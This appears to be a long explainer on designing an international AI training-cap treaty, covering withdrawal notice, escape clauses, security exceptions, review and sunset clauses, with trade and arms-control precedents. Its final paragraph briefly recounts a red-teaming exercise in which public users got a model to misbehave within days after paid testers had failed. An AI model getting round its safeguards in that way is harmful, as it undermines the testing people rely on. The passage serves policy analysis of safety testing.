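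The calculation leaves no room for delay. Suppose the outsider needs T months to build its data centre, the members take D months to notice, and a member needs R months to prepare its own training run after the notice period ends. With a notice period of N months, the member is ready in time only if:

D + N + R ≤ T

The length of the training run doesn't matter if both countries need the same time. If construction takes four months (T = 4), a four-month notice period works only if the members notice the construction on the first day and can start training as soon as they are free to. If noticing and preparing take a month each, the notice period can be at most two months. With the same delays and a twelve-month construction time, it could be ten months. Four months is therefore the longest notice period that could work in Finke's scenario, and a safe one is probably shorter.

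The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires twelve months' notice to withdraw. If an outsider built its data centre in four months and the members had the same two months of delays, a member would be ready in month fourteen, ten months after the outsider. But Finke's scenario assumes that the members can't reliably predict or prevent the outsider's expansion, while Scher and colleagues want members to keep AI chips away from countries that refuse to join. If those restrictions worked, the outsider couldn't build the data centre.

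One of the draft's authors argued in an online discussion that leaving would not be very attractive, because members would have access to chips for running existing models, while outsiders would either be denied them or risk having their AI projects disrupted. The same author had little confidence in the specific withdrawal terms, because the team has no special expertise in them, and expected governments to negotiate them at length. That seems right, because the twelve-month period depends on chip controls that nobody has built yet.

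The notice period also has to protect the remaining members from the one that leaves. A longer period gives them more time for diplomacy, sanctions or secret preparation, but a member that responds by giving notice itself still becomes free later than the first. Suppose the United States gives notice and China takes a month to decide to do the same. If other members keep the agreement in force, China becomes free a month after the United States, whether the notice period is four months or twelve.

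The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 avoided this gap because one party's notice ended the treaty for everyone. Japan gave notice in December 1934 (Finke's account puts it more than a decade later), and the limits on all five navies ended two years after the notice. An AI treaty could likewise end for everyone if either the United States or China gave notice. Giving every member this power would be riskier, since a small country with little interest in AI could end the cap.

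Scher and colleagues' draft requires a departing state to hand over or disable its large chip clusters, which would be a stronger protection if the state complied. But a government leaving because it feared being overtaken would have to give up the chips it needed most, so it might prefer to stop complying without giving notice. It could then keep its chips and get a head start. Helfer's warning about withdrawal terms that are too harsh applies here, unless the other members could take the chips by force.

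Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. Finke cites the disputes over the missile and non-proliferation treaties and the relative success of the Washington treaty. But the Washington treaty had a withdrawal clause, and Japan used it at the first opportunity. A cap without such a clause would also fall under Article 56, which could lead to years of argument about whether it was a disarmament treaty.

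A treaty might do better with two notice periods. A member could leave on twelve months' notice for any reason it considered important enough, but on two months' notice if the treaty's inspectors confirmed that a country outside the treaty was building a data centre capable of exceeding the cap. A member would find it harder to invent an inspectors' finding than an "extraordinary event". But the inspectors would have to gather evidence about a country that had never agreed to let them in, and if they took six weeks to decide, a member that then gave two months' notice might leave too late.

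## Escape clauses, safeguards and national security exceptions

Some treaties contain an *escape clause*, which lets a party temporarily suspend an obligation without leaving the treaty. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, for example, a state may suspend certain rights during a public emergency that threatens "the life of the nation". It may go only as far as the emergency strictly requires, and it must tell the other parties which rights it has suspended and why.

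A *trade safeguard* is an escape clause that lets a government that has promised low tariffs raise them for a few years if a surge of imports is seriously injuring a domestic industry. The government is supposed to compensate the countries that lose sales. If it doesn't, they may eventually raise tariffs in return.

A *national security exception* puts conduct outside the rule. A state that relies on one has not suspended the rule, so it usually faces no end date and owes no compensation. An escape clause might let a state exceed the cap on AI training for sixty days after an attack, while a security exception might mean that its defence ministry never has to observe the cap.

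Escape clauses are common in trade and human rights treaties but seem to be rarer overall than other kinds of flexibility, according to Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements*. Koremenos's *Flexibility provisions in the design of international law* (2016) reports that treaties in a random sample differ widely in their use of escape clauses, even when they deal with the same subject. So the subject of an AI treaty wouldn't by itself settle whether it should have one.

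### Why escape needs a price

*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) explains escape clauses, which let governments set aside a treaty's rules, as a response to uncertainty about domestic politics. In its model, two governments agree to keep trade barriers low, but the pressure each faces from its own firms changes unpredictably from year to year. Without an escape clause, the agreement is safe only if each government would lose more from the end of cooperation than it could ever gain by breaking the rule. With one, a government under unusual pressure can break the rule for a year, openly accept a penalty and then return to compliance. The other government tolerates this because it may need the clause itself later.

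The price of using the escape clause must fall within a certain range. Suppose future cooperation under the training cap is worth 40 to each state, as in the first example of the compliance condition. In an ordinary year, a state would gain 4 by exceeding the cap. In a crisis, which has a 10 percent chance of happening each year, it would gain 60. If it left the agreement for good during a crisis, it would gain the 60 but lose the 40 from future cooperation, for a net gain of 20.

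| Price of suspending | Net gain from suspending, ordinary year | Net gain from suspending, crisis | Net gain from leaving, crisis | What the state does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 58 | 20 | Suspends every year |
| 20 | −16 | 40 | 20 | Suspends only in a crisis |
| 50 | −46 | 10 | 20 | Leaves in the first crisis |

At a price of 2, both states suspend the cap every year and it restrains nobody. At 50, the clause is too expensive to use, so the first crisis ends the agreement. If each state has its own 10 percent chance of a crisis, there is about an 88 percent chance that one of them will leave within ten years. Any price between 4 and 40 avoids both problems. (The example holds the value of future cooperation at 40 throughout. In the full model this value depends on the price, because cooperation is worth less when the other side can suspend it cheaply.)

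The range of workable prices for using the escape clause shrinks if AI makes exceeding the cap more tempting. If the gain from exceeding it in an ordinary year rose above 40, no escape clause could help, because any price high enough to prevent routine use would be higher than what a government would lose by leaving. The range also shrinks if a government is impatient, because it values future cooperation less and will leave rather than pay a high price.

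In the model, a state pays without coercion because paying preserves its standing as a cooperator, so the treaty's institution only has to confirm the payment and tell the other party. The two governments may still disagree about the amount. Rosendorff and Milner expect a government that lobbyists can easily capture to want a low payment, and one that can absorb shocks to want a high one.

They also note that most Cold War arms control treaties, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, had no escape clause. They argue that this is because arms control is less exposed to sudden domestic pressure than trade is. By that reasoning, an AI agreement would need an escape clause more than a missile treaty did, because it would restrict large companies with many investors and customers.

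But another reason for the difference may be that imports can resume when a temporary tariff ends, whereas a model trained while the rules are suspended still exists afterwards. One suspension could give a state most of what it would have gained by leaving the agreement, so an escape clause copied from trade law would be dangerous unless it also dealt with what the state had built.

### How trade safeguards have worked

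Before a member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) imposes a safeguard, it must hold a public investigation and find that increased imports are causing or threatening serious injury to an industry. The safeguard can last four years, or eight if the government makes a new finding that justifies an extension. The government must gradually loosen any safeguard that lasts more than a year. After a safeguard ends, the government generally has to wait as long as the safeguard lasted, and at least two years, before imposing another on the same product.

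A government that used the original escape clause, Article XIX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), faced demands for compensation or retaliation from affected exporters. Rosendorff and Milner report that governments invoked it only 150 times between 1950 and 1994 but had used antidumping duties more than two thousand times since 1970. Those duties are meant for goods sold abroad at unfairly low prices and require no compensation. Governments also pressed exporters to limit their sales "voluntarily".

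When governments created the WTO, they banned these voluntary limits and made safeguards easier to use. Exporting countries can no longer retaliate during a safeguard's first three years if imports have risen in absolute terms and the safeguard follows the rules. Rosendorff and Milner see this as evidence that governments adjust the penalty for using an escape clause when it is too high. That seems right, but governments also had other reasons to prefer antidumping duties, which can target a single country and don't require proof of serious injury.

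The payments also mattered less than the model suggests. Helfer cites the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc, who found that compensation and retaliation had come to play only a trivial role in the use of Article XIX. Governments increasingly had to justify a safeguard by showing that they met its conditions, and other members could challenge them if they didn't.

A legal challenge does little to deter misuse of an escape clause if it takes too long. In March 2002 the United States imposed safeguard tariffs of up to 30 percent on steel. WTO judges ruled against the tariffs in November 2003, and President Bush lifted them the next month, with the EU ready to retaliate. By then American steelmakers had received more than twenty months of protection. The United States paid no compensation, because WTO rulings generally require a government to stop a violation but not to make up for past harm.

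In October 2026, the WTO's safeguards committee noted the increasing use of safeguards and reviewed actions on 39 products, 11 of them steel or other metals (WTO, 2026). Recent trade conflicts are a likelier cause of the increase than the easier terms for using safeguards, which governments adopted three decades ago.

### Who decides what counts as security

Article XXI of the GATT lets a state take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", provided the action concerns nuclear materials, arms or military supplies, or is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The main dispute is whether "which it considers" applies to these conditions as well as to necessity. If it does, a state can declare an emergency and nobody may question it; if not, a WTO panel can check whether there was an emergency.

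A WTO panel first ruled on whether it could review a country's use of the security exception in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (WTO, 2019). In 2016 Russia stopped trucks and trains from Ukraine from crossing its territory directly to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, and banned some goods from making the journey at all. Ukraine complained, and Russia replied that the panel had nothing to decide because Russia had invoked the security exception. The United States, which was not a party to the case, also argued that panels could not review such claims.

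The panel disagreed. It reasoned that the listed circumstances are there to limit a state's discretion, which they could not do if the state alone decided whether they existed. It divided the decision into four questions:

| Question | Who decides | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a war or other emergency? | Panel | Objective facts |
| Which essential security interests were at stake? | State | Good faith |
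| Could the action plausibly protect them? | Panel | The link must not be implausible |
| Was the action necessary? | State | None |

The panel defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political and economic differences are not enough on their own. The further a situation is from armed conflict, the more precisely a state must explain which interests it is protecting.

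Russia won the case anyway. It had described the emergency only vaguely, partly through a "hypothetical question" that it said avoided disclosing secret information. The panel found this barely enough, because the United Nations General Assembly had already recognised an armed conflict. The panel also considered responsibility for the emergency irrelevant, so Russia could rely on a crisis it had done much to create. If an AI agreement used the same test, a state could provoke a confrontation and then cite it as a reason to exceed the cap.

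The test is lenient, but a state can fail it. In 2020 another panel applied it to Saudi Arabia, which had cut ties with Qatar. The panel found that the break in relations did not plausibly explain why Saudi Arabia had failed to prosecute a broadcaster that pirated Qatari sports channels.

### The American steel tariffs

In 2018 the United States put tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium, citing national security. The Wilson Center's *Recent WTO Ruling Against the United States Highlights Challenges in Dispute Resolution* lists China, Turkey, Norway and Switzerland as the countries whose complaints led to rulings. In December 2022 the WTO panel (2022) in China's case did not find that the United States had acted during a war or other emergency in international relations. The United States had pointed to evidence that included international statements of concern about excess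 steel capacity, but the panel was not persuaded that the problem was severe enough to be such an emergency.

The United States appealed, although it had been blocking appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body and nobody was left to hear the case. Kobayashi (2024), in *United States — Certain Measures on Steel and Aluminium Products*, calls this an "empty appeal" that kept WTO members from adopting the ruling. The law firm Wiley explained in *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232* that the disputes were on hold indefinitely and the United States would not have to change its tariffs. In November 2026, a group of 132 members proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the vacancies, and the United States refused again (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026).

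The rulings also revealed a gap between the rules on safeguards and those on security measures. The 2022 panel found that the security exception did not justify the tariffs, but also that the safeguard rules did not apply, because the United States had acted under the security exception. Turkey had meanwhile retaliated as if the tariffs were safeguards. Trade Law Daily's *WTO Says Turkey's Retaliatory Duties on US Section 232 Measures Violate Global* (2023) reports that another panel ruled in December 2023 that Turkey had no right to do so. A government could therefore avoid the retaliation that safeguard rules permit by calling its tariff a security measure, even if the security claim later failed. Rosendorff and Milner's model predicts this substitution when one way out carries a smaller penalty than another.

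The United States wants to end this kind of review. In March 2026 it proposed that WTO members agree on an interpretation of Article XXI under which a panel would only "note" that a state had invoked the exception. It argues that litigation over security is futile because no government will withdraw a measure it considers essential. The Biden administration made a similar proposal in December 2024, but suggested that other countries could rebalance by bringing a *non-violation claim*, which seeks compensation for lost trade without alleging that anyone broke a rule. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) asks whether the Trump administration still supports that remedy, which the security passage of its proposal does not mention.

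The American argument is partly right, since the 2022 rulings did not remove the tariffs. But a ruling can be useful even if the losing state ignores it, because it can give other countries a legal right to retaliate and make a false claim more embarrassing. The United States says many members have expressed similar views over the years, while Akin Gump's *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* describes the country as largely alone in its view. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that members ended a two-day meeting in autumn 2026 without deciding on any of the proposed reforms.

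For decades, governments' own restraint limited the use of Article XXI more than judges did. The 2019 panel found that governments had mostly invoked the emergency clause over armed conflicts and acute crises, and had generally kept security separate from ordinary trade disputes. The steel tariffs seem to have weakened that habit. Neither the text of the exception nor the reason for keeping it narrow had changed, but a powerful government found it convenient to read the text more broadly.

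### Chip export controls

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and two months later China complained to the WTO. The GATT generally prohibits export bans, so the United States would need an exception to defend these controls. Under the 2019 panel's approach, rivalry between the two countries might not count as an emergency. The United States would have a better argument under Article XXI's exception for goods traded "directly or indirectly" to supply a military establishment. That argument is straightforward for chips sold to an army but harder for chips sold to a shopping website, although a Chinese cloud company could rent the same chips to both.

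The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues could run into the same problem, because many of the countries it would deny AI chips would be WTO members with a right to complain. The treaty's supporters would therefore want a broad security exception in trade law and a narrow one in the AI treaty. It would be awkward for a government to ask China to accept inspectors' judgement about an AI emergency after insisting for years that only it could judge its own security needs.

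### Security exemptions in the first AI laws

Article 3 of the Council of Europe's AI convention has exemptions for national security and national defence. A party doesn't have to apply the convention to AI activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that it respects international law, including human rights law, and its own democratic institutions. Matters of national defence fall outside the convention completely. A state can rely on either exemption indefinitely, without reporting that it is doing so or proving an emergency.

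The EU's AI Act similarly excludes systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by governments or private contractors. The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion somewhat, because a company that sells the same system to an army and to hospitals must still follow the Act. A system built for an army also comes under the Act if the police later start using it.

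The Act's exception for police use of live facial recognition is much tighter. Police generally may not use the technology in public places, except for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child or preventing an imminent terrorist attack. A judge or independent authority must approve each use. In an urgent case, the police may start first and request approval within 24 hours, but if the request is rejected, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. None of these rules would apply to an intelligence agency scanning the same place purely for national security, though national law and human rights law might still restrict it.

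The exemptions are broad partly because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, which limited EU legislators' power to regulate it. Governments negotiating the convention were also unlikely to accept European scrutiny of their intelligence services. In *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us about global AI*, Javadi says the United States, China and many European countries might refuse to sign a binding United Nations treaty that covered security systems and private companies. He compares this to the nuclear weapons ban, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

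A national security exemption does more harm to some rules than to others. A law on credit decisions can work well without covering the army, because the army's targeting software doesn't affect how fairly banks lend. But a training cap is meant to reassure a rival, and the rival may worry most about military systems. If the cap exempted defence projects, each state would have to assume the other was using the exemption, and the benefit of future cooperation that holds the agreement together would mostly disappear.

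A defence exemption would also be easy to exploit. A company that wanted to exceed the cap could look for a defence contract, train the model in a military data centre and later find civilian uses for it. Rules on those later uses would not help, because the cap is meant to stop anyone from creating the model. Inspectors could not tell an exempt training run from a forbidden one without entering the military site, which the exemption would presumably prevent.

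### Designing an escape clause for an AI agreement

An escape clause with strict conditions would be safer than a general exemption, and governments might accept it more readily than a rule with no way out. The clause could require an independent body to find that an emergency exists. Judges would be too slow, since the panel in the Russian case issued its report about two and a half years after Ukraine complained. The EU's rule on facial recognition is a better model, because it lets the police act first but makes them stop if they can't get approval.

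For the training cap, a state might be free to exceed the limit immediately but have to stop after fourteen days unless inspectors had confirmed the facts it relied on. The agreement could divide the questions as in the Russian case. Inspectors would check whether an outsider was building a large data centre, as they might before a short-notice withdrawal, and the state would judge how to respond. The United States might still object to any outside review, but it might find a report on a building easier to accept than a ruling on its security interests.

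Automatic expiry prevents a suspension from continuing by default, but it achieves little if a government can keep renewing the suspension. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, France declared a state of emergency and told the Council of Europe that it might have to depart from the European Convention on Human Rights. It extended the emergency repeatedly until November 2017. An AI agreement could limit a government's total suspension time, for example to sixty days in any two years, and require a waiting time between suspensions, as the WTO does for safeguards.

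Even sixty days could be enough to finish a dangerous model, so the right to use any model trained above the cap should expire with the suspension. The agreement could require the state to place such models in storage that both sides monitor, much as the European police must delete their results. It would be hard to prove that nobody had kept a copy, but a limit on how far a state could exceed the cap, perhaps threefold, would reduce the damage if somebody had.

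Disclosure is less burdensome, but states often neglect it. Citing British figures, the United States' *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026) reports that 113 WTO members, more than two thirds of the total, had not submitted their 2025 subsidy notifications by the responsible committee's last meeting of the year. It recommends treating reported measures more favorably than unreported ones. An AI agreement could apply this strictly by treating a suspension as a use of the escape clause only if the state reported it within a day, and otherwise as a breach. The state could disclose the location, the number of chips and the planned length of the run while keeping its purpose secret.

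Another option is to let the other parties suspend the same obligation. This needs no judge and penalizes escape immediately, as retaliation does in trade. But while two countries that raise tariffs mainly make each other somewhat poorer, two that suspend a training cap produce two dangerous models instead of one. The penalty would also be uneven. Permission to train a larger model is of little use to a country without the chips to do it, so a state with a large lead in chips could suspend the cap at little risk.

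A different kind of penalty would avoid this. For instance, the suspending state could have to switch off a fifth of its AI chips for six months afterwards, which would cost its companies revenue without adding to the danger. Inspectors could verify the shutdown, and by accepting it the state would show that it meant to return, as in Rosendorff and Milner's model. The right fraction would be hard to set in advance, because the value of both the chips and the extra training would keep changing.

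An AI agreement could list duties that no state may ever suspend. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights does this for the bans on torture and slavery, among others. The duty to admit inspectors should probably be on the list, because without inspectors nobody could confirm an emergency, check that a suspension had ended or see whether the state had done what the agreement required in return.

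Such a list does little by itself, as human rights treaties also show. Helfer describes two studies of declared emergencies. One found that the governments most likely to use the escape clauses were stable democracies, where courts and voters could hold them to account. The other found that autocracies increased their violations during these emergencies, including of some rights that the treaties forbid them to suspend, but found no such increase in democracies. Even in a democracy, courts and voters are unlikely to know about a secret training run. The ban on suspending inspections would therefore depend on how quickly the other state noticed that its inspectors had lost access, and on what it was prepared to do about it.

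## Review conferences, expiry dates and renewal

A state that suspends the training cap under an escape clause is supposed to return to the same rule. Many agreements also set a date on which the parties must decide whether the rule itself should change or end. A *review conference* is a scheduled meeting of a treaty's parties to assess how it is working and what should change. A *sunset clause* ends a rule on a set date unless someone renews it.

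Under either device, the most important term is usually the default, meaning what happens if the parties can't agree.

| Agreement | Default if the parties can't agree | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Treaty continues | Third failed review in a row, May 2026 |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Old rules continue, with no new ones | No treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons, November 2026 |
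| United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement | Agreement runs until 2036, with a review every year | United States refused to extend, July 2026 |
| New START | Treaty ends | Expired, February 2026 |

The default outcome when the parties can't agree on renewal affects who has to make concessions. Suppose keeping the training cap for another five years is worth 20 to the United States and 5 to China. If the cap lapses by default, China can threaten to block renewal, which would lose China only 5, and demand concessions worth up to 20 from the United States. If the cap continues by default, China would have to threaten to withdraw instead.

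### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty gained and gave up

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 with a first term of 25 years, partly because West Germany, Italy and some other states without nuclear weapons didn't want to renounce them permanently. A conference would then decide by majority whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. In May 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely without a vote, because most clearly supported doing so. As part of the bargain, they strengthened the five-yearly reviews, set a goal of completing a ban on nuclear tests by 1996, and called for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

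The main gain from extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely in 1995 was that no later conference could end it by failing to agree. A state that gives up nuclear weapons wants to know that its neighbours will still be bound in twenty years, and a renewal date would give all of them a reason to keep open the option of building nuclear weapons. If the parties had instead chosen another 25 years, the next decision would have come in 2020, between two failed review conferences.

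Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, explain the last three failed review conferences. In 2015 the United States blocked the final document over a proposed conference on the Middle East. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. In May 2026 the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons", and Iran refused. None of these disputes was about whether the treaty should continue, so the treaty might have survived a majority vote on renewal. But states might also have bargained much harder if its survival had been at stake.

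States without nuclear weapons gave up the leverage of making each extension depend on progress towards disarmament, which the treaty requires the nuclear powers to pursue. Governments did finish the test ban treaty in 1996, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999 and it has never entered into force. At the 2026 conference, the five recognised nuclear powers worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft, according to Flatoff and Kimball. The first version also included the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely doesn't entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely, but the final version left it out, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

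It is hard to say how much this leverage was worth. Most states without nuclear weapons would be less safe if the treaty lapsed, so the nuclear powers might have treated a threat to end it as a bluff.

The treaty's obligations remain in force after the failed reviews, as the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, pointed out. But the reviews have become a poor way to improve the treaty. The conference's president said nobody had updated its machinery for some 26 years. The United States proposed adopting the section on strengthening future reviews separately, and Japan agreed, but Russia and China objected to taking one part out of the package. The draft would have introduced structured discussions of the nuclear powers' own reports, a reform that failed along with the sentence on Iran. An AI treaty could avoid losing reforms this way by letting its review conference adopt uncontroversial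 decisions one at a time.

### Consensus and autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has 128 parties and a separate protocol for each kind of weapon it restricts, such as blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so any one state can block a decision. In November 2026 they held a review conference in Geneva, where many governments hoped to start negotiating a protocol on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention.

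Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Seven countries had proposed finishing a draft protocol in 2027. The diplomat chairing this part of the conference suggested 2028 instead, with fifteen days of negotiation in each year (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

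The first day went badly because of a dispute over observers' rights (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how supporters weakened the text to win over Russia and the United States. By Thursday evening, delegates had bracketed the main parts of the proposal and suggested "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed to understand, and later an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three they were gone. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

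Løvold works for Lex International, which wants a treaty, but the Associated Press described the result similarly. It reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) that governments had agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules.

The UN Secretary-General asked the conference for a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026)). In an earlier resolution, the UN General Assembly had asked the parties to finish their preparatory work "with a view to future negotiations". Opposition went beyond the two largest nuclear powers. According to a UN transcript, Turkey said the expert group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI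 Mandate Still Unclear* (2026) reports that the UN's draft report on the conference doesn't identify which government caused the deadlock.

The outcome was slightly better than the campaigners' reaction suggests. The expert group's previous task was only to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). It completed them in September 2026, and governments have now agreed to work on the instrument itself. Nakamitsu called this a "significant achievement", while accepting that others would view it more pessimistically. But Russia or the United States can still block the result in 2028.

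The Non-Proliferation Treaty's reviews also work by consensus, but when they fail, a strong rule stays in place. In Geneva, failure left autonomous weapons without a treaty of their own, so governments that wanted no new rule could get their way by waiting. Supporters made their concessions in the middle of the night because only they would lose if the conference ended without a decision.

Governments can start negotiations without consensus. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) explains that any party can propose a protocol under Article 8 of the convention, and the UN must convene a negotiating conference if a majority agrees. But Article 8 also requires the conference to adopt a protocol the same way as the original convention, which states adopted by consensus, so a reluctant government might try to block it there. Governments could instead negotiate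 a separate treaty, as they did with the landmine ban in 1997 after consensus talks under this convention disappointed them. But the largest military powers could stay out, as they did from that ban, so a separate treaty would be little use for a training cap.

### The trade agreement that the United States would not extend

The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada took effect on 1 July 2020 with a term of 16 years. The three governments must review it after six years. If all three confirm in writing that they want to extend it, a new 16-year term begins and the next review comes six years later. If any government refuses, the agreement stays in force, but they must review it every year until they agree to extend it or it expires.

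The USMCA's renewal terms were a compromise. The first Trump administration had proposed a five-year sunset because it didn't want another "eternal" trade agreement, according to Brookings' *USMCA review reviewed* (2026). Canada, Mexico and much of American business feared that frequent expiry dates would discourage investment. Investors could never rely on a five-year agreement for a factory that needs ten years to recover its cost. Under the compromise, the agreement would always have at least ten years left, as long as every review succeeded and nobody used the separate right to withdraw.

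On 1 July 2026, Mexico and Canada supported an extension of the USMCA, but the United States refused to renew the agreement "in its current form". White & Case's *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* (2026) explains that tariff preferences and investment protections are unaffected, and that the three leaders can still agree on the extension at any time before July 2036. The refusal therefore matters more as time passes, because an investor who had ten years of the agreement left in 2026 will have only five in 2031 if the deadlock continues.

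There isn't yet good evidence about how the refusal affected investment. OMFIF's *What the USMCA non-extension means for North America* (2026) reports that foreign direct investment in Mexico reached a record $23.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026, but only $1.7 billion of it was new investment. Most of the rest was profit reinvested by foreign companies already in Mexico. This would be consistent with companies waiting for the review. But the quarter ended three months before the refusal, and carmakers also faced a 25 percent American tariff that the agreement didn't prevent. Investment in avocado orchards would be a better test, because growers depend heavily on the agreement's zero tariff and need years to recover their money.

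The United States also used the review to bargain over other matters. Brookings says that discussion drifted from improving the agreement to steel tariffs, migration, fentanyl and organised crime. The mechanism seems to encourage this, because a government that refuses an extension keeps all the benefits of the agreement for another ten years and can ask for concessions every year. Brookings concludes that the mechanism worked and that governments should use it for its proper purpose, which seems too generous to the mechanism. In an AI agreement with the same clause, either state could withhold renewal to win something on trade or military bases, and companies would not know whether the dispute had anything to do with AI.

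### New START and the single extension

New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads. It ran for ten years from February 2011 and allowed one extension of up to five years. The two governments extended it by the full five years in February 2021, two days before it would have expired, though Finke says it was a month before. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, accusing the United States of non-compliance, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

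No treaty had replaced New START when the non-proliferation conference ended in May 2026. Russia had offered to respect the treaty's limits for one more year, and Flatoff and Kimball report that Russia and China were still urging the United States to consider the offer. The United States wanted talks that also covered China, whose nuclear forces are growing. A Chinese official told the conference that China had "no interest" in such talks.

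The extension of New START gave the United States and Russia five more years to negotiate a successor, but by then they no longer agreed on which countries a new treaty should cover. The gap after the original START treaty lapsed in December 2009 did much less harm because the two governments were already close to agreeing on its replacement. They said they would continue to work in the spirit of the old treaty, and New START took effect fourteen months later.

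### Whether legislatures really review expiring laws

A legislature can renew an expiring law by itself, which should make review easier than it is between rival countries, but the results have been mixed. In the 1970s and early 1980s, most American states passed sunset laws that closed public agencies unless legislators renewed them. Several states later abandoned or suspended the system because reviews took a lot of time and closed few agencies. Texas assigned the reviews to a permanent commission with its own staff, and has abolished dozens of agencies.

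Counterterrorism laws show how a temporary power can become permanent. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 set sixteen surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. Congress briefly postponed that date and then made fourteen of the provisions permanent in March 2006. Britain passed a temporary terrorism law in 1974 and kept it in force, through several new versions, until 2001.

Later reviews of American surveillance powers led to changes. Some temporary provisions lapsed briefly in June 2015, and when Congress restored them, it also ended the government's bulk collection of telephone records. The expiry date gave Congress a deadline, but the decisive information came from Edward Snowden, a contractor who had leaked details of the programme two years earlier. A sunset clause in an AI law would probably work better if the law also required someone to collect and publish evidence before the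 renewal vote.

A law can also expire even when most legislators want to keep it. In March 2004 the US Senate voted 52 to 47 to extend a ten-year ban on certain semi-automatic weapons. The bill containing the extension then failed, and the ban ended that September. Opponents of an expiring AI safety duty could end it by delaying the renewal vote, without showing that the duty was mistaken.

Repeated expiry also creates recurring work for lobbyists. Congress created a temporary tax credit for research in 1981 and extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. The legal scholar Rebecca Kysar has argued that legislators benefit from temporary tax breaks because companies must keep courting them for renewals. The European Commission's powers to update the AI Act, by contrast, renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Automatic renewal protects the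 powers from delay, but it doesn't require anyone to show that they still work.

### Finke's conditions for relaxing an AI agreement

Negotiators could loosen an AI agreement when the danger has fallen, instead of on a set date. Finke judges possible conditions for doing so by four criteria. *Accuracy* is whether a condition tracks the actual risk, even when interested parties try to manipulate it. *Verifiability* is whether everyone can tell that the condition is met. *Preservation of sovereignty* is how far a state can still act on its own judgement, and *precedent* is whether similar conditions have worked before. Assuming that governments see AI as about as dangerous as nuclear war looked in the 1960s, Finke would rank accuracy first, then roughly sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

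| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single worldwide AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Better preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
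| Leaving the condition for later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

These are one researcher's judgements, and some are debatable. Finke rates the absence of incidents as medium for accuracy, but also says a safe record under the cap may reveal little about larger models. Finke also rates the precedent for having no relaxation condition as medium in the table but low in the accompanying text.

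*Preparedness* covers safety research and society's ability to cope with AI. It is the only condition that Finke rates high for accuracy, but it is hard to turn into a test. One option is to have a council of experts judge it, though governments might disagree with the council or give more weight to unemployment than to rogue AI. Other options would require mathematical proof that a system can't produce certain harmful outputs, or an account of a model's internal concepts that fully explains its behaviour.

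A more practical test would be to pay people to try to make a model misbehave. Finke describes one such exercise, in which testers spent 3,000 hours on a system and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When its developers opened the system to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty based on the first result would have loosened the cap for a vulnerable system, so the parties would have to agree on who does the testing and for how long.

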